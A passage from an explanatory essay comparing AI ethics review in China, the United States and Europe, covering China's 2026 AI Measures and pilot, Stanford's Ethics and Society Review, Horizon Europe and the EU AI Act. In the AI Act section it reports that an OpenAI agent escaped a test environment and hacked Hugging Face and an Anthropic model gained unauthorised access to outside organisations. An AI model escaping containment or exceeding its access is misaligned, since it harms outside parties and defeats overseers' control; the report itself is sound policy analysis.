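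### Permission to develop and permission to deploy

If the chatbot is on the list, the company would normally apply to its provincial authority for an expert panel, but Article 26 may exempt it. A project can skip the panel if China already regulates it through registration, filing or approval, and if that regulation covers ethics. The article names three such areas: recommendation algorithms, generative AI, and "deep synthesis" (AI-made images, voices and video). The 2023 Measures had a narrower exception, for activities that need official approval, whereas a filing may be enough under Article 26.

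A public chatbot seems a good candidate for the exception, though this is not certain. Under China's 2023 interim rules on generative AI, providers must respect social morality and ethics, and services that can influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms. The Chinese text of the exception requires ethical compliance to serve as "approval conditions, regulatory content" (审批条件、监管内容), with only a list comma between the two. CSET translates the same passage in the draft with "and", Geopolitechs with "or". If both conditions must hold, a regime based on filing rather than approval might not qualify. The article does not specify who decides whether the exception applies.

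Even when Article 26 applies, it removes only the panel. The service centre must still review the project, and under the 2023 rules the company must still wait for approval before it starts work. Registration comes much later, when the company has a finished service to offer the public, and officials then look mainly at security and banned content. A company with ethics approval must still register before it launches its chatbot, and registration does not excuse a missing ethics review.

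The exception therefore means that a company misses an expert panel's review of its plan while it could still change the plan cheaply. By the time of registration, the company has spent its money and built the model. A laboratory that builds a similar model but never offers it to the Chinese public cannot avoid the panel this way, because the generative AI rules do not apply to it. Unreleased research could therefore face an outside check earlier than a product meant for millions of people.

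Geopolitechs also reports that companies must now submit proof of ethics review when they file their algorithms. None of the 37 articles of the AI Measures requires this. China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which govern the filing, require providers to have a system for ethics review and to file a self-assessment report, but they do not list a committee's approval among the items to submit. Officials may ask for that approval in practice, but a company could not learn this from the published rules.

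### The pilot programme

On 9 May 2026 the industry ministry announced a trial of the new system. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reports that it would begin in the provinces and province-level cities that host national pilot zones for AI innovation. By 2022 ten provinces and province-level cities had such zones, including Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong and Zhejiang. The ministry wanted these regions to refine their review rules, help organisations form committees, explore setting up service centres and turn their experience into technical standards. Xinhua gave algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence on AI as examples of the risks behind the programme.

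SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review*, from a European project that monitors Chinese standards, lists the pilot's targets. Each province was to nominate one or two cities and submit a plan by 20 May, 11 days after the announcement. The pilot would run from 1 June to 30 November and produce more than five standards, a database of risk cases and some technical tools. Provincial authorities were to hold at least three expert reviews of high-risk projects during the pilot. If that means three in each province, ten provinces would hold about 30, enough to test the procedure but covering only a tiny fraction of China's AI projects.

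MLex's *China to start pilot AI-ethics review across key industries in June* (2026) describes the pilot as requiring reviews by companies and research institutions. SESEC's account focuses more on what cities must deliver. Successful regions can expect publicity, favourable policies and funding. These rewards may encourage cities to hold reviews and draft standards, but a city has no obvious incentive to stop a local company's project.

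The ministry gave a brief update on 26 August. In *工信部：正在组织多个城市开展人工智能伦理审查* ("Industry ministry is organising AI ethics review in several cities"), the *Beijing News* (2026) reported that several cities were carrying out ethics reviews and providing services. The report named no cities and gave no figures for reviews, refusals or service centres.

The pilot ended on 30 November, less than a week ago, and no results seem to be public yet. It is also unclear how many service centres have opened. The cities' final reports should show how many projects reviewers examined, but it would be more useful to know how many they changed or stopped, and why. There appears to be no public example so far of a committee, service centre or panel refusing an AI project under the 2026 rules.

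### Company committees and review software

Some companies had ethics committees long before the AI Measures. SenseTime, a Hong Kong-listed company known for facial recognition, set one up in 2020 and included outsiders. A few months earlier, the United States had placed SenseTime on an export blacklist over its alleged role in the surveillance of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, which the company denies. SenseTime has publicly described its committee and review process, but there seems to be no public record of the committee's individual decisions, including whether it has ever turned down a profitable contract.

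Zhao wrote in 2025 that Chinese ethics review was often a formality or existed only on paper, and he blamed vague rules about scope, standards and procedure. The AI Measures address procedure more than scope or standards. The first annual committee reports to cover the new rules are due by 31 March 2027, but the AI Measures do not require anyone to publish them.

Other developers are trying to automate part of the work, which Article 6 encourages. In July 2025, Fudan University in Shanghai showed the first version of an ethics review program called "Mirror" (Yi Jian in Chinese). Fudan University's *AI-Empowered Technology Ethics Review* (2025) describes it as the first of its kind in the world. Version 2.0 followed on 17 July 2026. According to the university's *Ethics Review Agent System "Mirror" 2.0 Debuts at WAIC 2026* (2026), the philosopher Wang Guoyu's team developed it with two computer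 science teams and an institute that Fudan runs with the China Association for Science and Technology.

Such a program could help a small service centre find gaps in a long application. It could also make rubber-stamping faster if busy members accept its report without checking it. A fair test would give Mirror and several experienced committees the same files and compare the problems they find. No such test appears to be public, and two launches at a trade conference do not show that reviews have improved.

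More specific guidance may help reviewers more. On 30 November 2026, the last day of the pilot, the science ministry issued ethics guidelines for developing intelligent robots, written by the AI subcommittee of the National Science and Technology Ethics Commission. The state broadcaster CCTV (2026) summarised them in *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发* ("China issues ethics guidelines for intelligent robot development"). Under the guidelines, robots must not pass themselves off as human, and people must be able to pause or stop them. Developers of highly autonomous robots should specify the points at which a person has to confirm a decision.

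Developers of companion robots should assess whether users will become dependent on the robots and find it hard to stop using them. They must not optimise the robots for longer use or stronger emotional attachment. A committee can check this rule fairly easily by asking what the developers are training the system to maximise.

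## How it compares with review in the United States and Europe

In the United States or Europe, a committee usually would not put that question to the maker of a companion robot before work began. But a doctor testing a new drug there must wait for ethics approval, just as a Chinese doctor must. Review before research is an old and international practice. The US Congress required it for much medical research in 1974, two years after newspapers revealed that government doctors in Tuskegee, Alabama, had left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated to study the disease. China's rules for hospitals follow much the same model. Under Article 12 of the 2023 Measures, issued by the Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology and its partner ministries, joint projects must also pass any review that their foreign partners' countries require.

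The systems differ most over research without human participants, which includes much AI development. In the United States, the main rules are federal regulations called the Common Rule, which cover research with human participants. The European Union has an ethics appraisal for grants from Horizon Europe, its main research programme, and its AI Act mostly governs products.

| | China's 2023 and 2026 rules | US Common Rule | Horizon Europe | EU AI Act |
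|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers review? | Work on people or animals, or other work that may pose ethical risks | Research on people or their private data | A grant application | Bringing AI to market or into use |
| Which harms count? | Harm to people, animals, the environment or public order | Mainly harm to participants | Harm to people, animals or the environment, and social effects of AI | Harm to health, safety or rights; wider social risks for the most powerful models |
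| Who is bound? | Institutions and companies | Researchers with federal funding or under federal regulation | Grant recipients | Mainly suppliers and professional users of AI |
| Who decides? | The employer's committee or an outside reviewer, plus a state panel for listed projects | A review board, often the institution's own | The Commission, advised by outside experts | Often the developer, with regulators able to investigate |
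| What follows? | Repeat review, generally every 12 months or 6 | Yearly review of riskier studies | Checks on selected projects | Monitoring, investigations and fines |

### What an American review board may consider

The Common Rule covers human research that federal agencies conduct, fund or regulate. The US health department's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) defines a human subject as a living individual about whom a researcher obtains information or samples through contact or intervention, or whose identifiable private information or samples a researcher uses. It defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge".

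A federally funded study that meets both definitions needs approval from an institutional review board (IRB) before it starts, unless it is exempt or an agency waives the rule. The exemptions are broad and cover many anonymous surveys, taste tests of wholesome food, and brief, harmless experiments such as asking adults to play an online game. They also cover the reuse of identifiable private information that is already publicly available, which matters for AI developers because they train models on huge amounts of text from the web.

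An IRB needs at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no personal or family tie to the institution. More than half of the members must attend a full meeting, and a majority of those present can approve a study. This means two votes can be enough on a five-member board, while a full meeting of a Chinese committee needs at least four. A single IRB reviewer may be enough for a low-risk study, whereas China requires two. Since the 2018 revision, many low-risk studies and those that have reached the data analysis stage no longer need yearly review. The Chinese rules are somewhat stricter on these points.

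The more important difference is in what an IRB may consider. Under section 46.111(a)(2), it must weigh the risks to participants against the benefits to them and the importance of the expected knowledge. It should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy. If a team photographs volunteers to improve facial recognition, the IRB checks that the volunteers consented and that the team stores the pictures safely, but it should not consider whether police might later use the software to track protesters. A Chinese committee could raise that issue, at least on paper, because it has to judge the project's social value and the fairness of its algorithm.

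There is a good argument for the American restriction. A board that could refuse a study because of its political consequences might block research on drug policy or policing because members disliked the likely findings, and few boards are good at predicting the distant effects of a discovery. But the later uses of AI research are often its main danger.

Most AI research never reaches an IRB, according to *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021). Boards such as Stanford's treat a study of an algorithm as research on software rather than on people. Companies are even less likely to need approval, because product development may not count as seeking generalizable knowledge and the Common Rule does not normally cover privately funded work. The Food and Drug Administration separately requires IRB review for most trials of drugs and medical devices, whoever funds them, but it does not regulate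 ordinary software.

*Exploring Ethics*, an article on digital health companies, describes how Facebook researchers altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 users in 2012 to see whether emotions spread online. They relied on the site's general terms of service instead of asking for explicit consent. Cornell University, whose researchers worked on the study, decided that the study did not need review by its IRB because Facebook had run the experiment itself.

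### Stanford ties review to money

In 2020, Stanford researchers created the Ethics and Society Review to cover the risks to society that IRBs leave out. They had no legal power to make anyone take part, so they worked with Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, which withholds its grants until applicants complete the review.

Applicants write a statement describing their project's main risks to society and how they will reduce them. The institute first chooses, on merit, which projects it wants to fund. A panel of academics, from fields as different as anthropology and medicine, then reads the statements, points out missing risks and discusses changes with the researchers. The panel can recommend against funding, but the institute makes the final decision.

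In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It followed up with the researchers at least once on all the large projects and 29% of the smaller ones. In surveys and interviews, 58% of researchers said the process had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to repeat it. These results are encouraging but limited, because the researchers were judging a process that controlled their funding, and a changed design does not necessarily prevent harm.

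Stanford HAI (2024) reported in a letter to the National Science Foundation, the main US funder of basic research outside medicine, that the ESR had worked with more than 250 researchers on over 160 proposals, worth more than $67 million. Bias was a risk in 80% of the institute's projects, deliberate misuse in 61% and worsening inequality in 60%. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* still required an ethics statement and listed the panel's recommendations among the selection criteria.

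However, the panel may never review the work of a Stanford laboratory with a different sponsor. The letter urged the National Science Foundation to ask all its applicants about possible harm to society. The foundation already asks about "broader impacts", but applicants competing for money have little reason to mention possible harms, and *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) points out that such criteria tend to stress benefits.

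### European grants and the AI Act

The European Union also ties ethics review to research funding, on a much larger scale. Every applicant for a Horizon Europe grant completes an ethics self-assessment, with questions on human participants, personal data, animals, the environment and AI. If the answers or the proposal suggest a problem, independent experts screen the project before the Commission signs the grant, and send complex cases for a fuller assessment. The experts can clear a project, recommend conditions for the grant agreement or advise against funding, and they can call for checks once work has begun. Researchers must also obtain any approval that national law requires before starting the activity concerned. The programme does not fund some kinds of work, including most research intended to make heritable changes to human genes, so He Jiankui's experiment would not have qualified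 for funding.

A company that funds its own research avoids this appraisal, and the AI Act mostly does not cover its early work. Article 2(6) excludes AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market or enters service, except for testing in real-world conditions. The Act therefore does not require a laboratory to get ethics approval before training a risky model.

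Developers of the most powerful models must also identify and reduce risks to society at large, as Euronews (2026) reported when the rules on AI models became enforceable in August. Under Article 55, these include risks that stem from a model's development. This is hard to reconcile with Article 2(8), and two incidents in the summer of 2026 led to a dispute over this tension. An OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

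The EU's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the office's first such requests to leading developers asked, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Lawyers questioned the office's authority. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the EU's AI Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. A Commission official replied that the office would not enforce the Act during testing, but could do so if a model escaped and affected the EU market.

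The Commission had not settled the matter by 6 December. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. Even if the Commission's reading prevails, companies would answer for an escape after it happened, but would still not need approval before running the test.

### Does China review earlier?

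The common contrast between early review in China and late review in the West is wrong for most medical research on people, but closer to the truth for AI research without human subjects. In the United States, the first outsider to raise an ethical question about such research may be a conference reviewer reading the finished paper. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) reports that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, adopted ethics guidelines in 2021, and that it conditionally accepted several papers and rejected one on ethical grounds. In 2023 the organisers of another conference, ICLR, screened 190 papers that had been flagged for ethics.

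US Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing advanced models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). It is still a proposal, like the other frontier AI bills before Congress. Developers would usually have trained a model before seeking this approval, while the Chinese rules require approval before development starts.

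Reviewers at Stanford and Horizon Europe see a project before it is funded. China's 2023 Measures require approval only before the work begins, by which time a team may already have its grant and be reluctant to change the plan. There is also little evidence of what early review in China achieves. The public record shows no rejections of AI projects under China's 2026 rules, compared with the single rejection at NeurIPS.

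### Are Western committees more independent?

The usual contrast between independent Western ethics committees and dependent Chinese ones confuses dependence on the host institution with dependence on the state.

Both countries have the first problem. An IRB often belongs to the university or hospital whose research it reviews, and its members may be the applicants' colleagues. The Common Rule requires only one member from outside the institution, while the Chinese rules require members from other organisations but set no number. Both systems make members with a conflict of interest stand aside. American boards have one clearer protection, which is that university officials may not approve a study the IRB has rejected, though they may block one it has approved. China's 2023 Measures protect committees less directly, by making it a violation to interfere with a review or start work without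 approval.

These safeguards do not remove commercial pressure. Eric Campbell and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2006 that more than a third of the IRB members they surveyed at American academic institutions had a recent financial relationship with industry. Some IRBs are businesses that charge for reviews, which raises the same worry as China's service centres. In 2009 undercover investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, sent a fictitious study of a surgical gel to three such boards. Two rejected it and one approved it. Zhou Weijia and colleagues' complaint about rubber-stamping in China is less specific but describes a similar weakness. The Commission appoints Horizon Europe's experts, so they have weaker ties to the applicant, although the Commission also wants its programme to produce results.

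China differs more on independence from the state. The 2022 Opinions call for the Party's centralised leadership over science, and the government's expert panels must take account of the country's technological needs. The AI Measures, in Geopolitechs' translation, list the "healthy development" of the AI industry among their purposes, so committees work under rules meant both to restrain the industry and to help it grow.

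The high-risk category for systems that can mobilise public opinion may protect people from manipulation, but it also suits a government that wants to control political speech. A committee could hardly reject that second aim, because the 2023 Measures bind its members to Chinese law. This probably matters little when the committee reviews a liver drug, but it could matter a great deal when it reviews surveillance software for the police.

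American rules also make exceptions for the state. The Common Rule excludes authorised intelligence and defence operations from its definition of research, and agency heads can waive many of its requirements. Some government work can therefore escape review, but these exceptions do not make national development a factor in an IRB's judgement of a study. There seem to be no comparable figures on how often Chinese and Western committees refuse projects, so it is hard to say how much these differences affect decisions.

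### A toxicity model under the three systems

In one of the ESR's cases, which had no human subjects, researchers wanted to build an algorithm that predicts whether new chemicals are toxic. Such a tool could keep dangerous substances out of medicines, but somebody could also use it to find better poisons. In 2022, scientists at a small American drug company reported that they had reversed the aim of a similar system, and that it had proposed 40,000 molecules in less than six hours, including the nerve agent VX.

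In the United States an IRB would have no reason to review the project, since it studies chemicals. Even if a board did review it, the board would probably set aside later misuse of the results as a long-range effect. The Stanford researchers, however, had to complete the ESR process to get their grant. Using the examples in the ESR's template, they identified the risk themselves and promised to publicise the tool's proper uses and monitor how people used it. After the panel encouraged them to do more, they consulted federal policymakers, companies and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate and went back to the ESR voluntarily. This prompted the ESR to develop a framework for addressing the misuse of AI in biomedicine. A private company could have built the same model without any of these discussions.

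In Europe, a team applying for a Horizon grant would have to declare its use of AI and answer questions about potential misuse of the results. The reviewers could recommend conditions, such as limits on who may use the model. A company funding the work itself would not face this review, and the AI Act would not cover the development stage. If the company later sold the model for screening chemicals, it would probably be too specialised for the Act's rules on general-purpose models and might not count as high-risk either. Laws on chemical weapons and exports would still apply.

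In China, both a university and a private company would probably have to apply for ethics review, because the AI Measures cover risks to life and health. An expert panel would probably not see the project, since no category on the high-risk list clearly fits. China is the only one of the three likely to require a privately funded team to seek ethics approval first. But the application only has to cover the tool's expected use, which is to avoid toxic chemicals, so the team could leave poisons out of it, and it would be up to the committee to ask about them.
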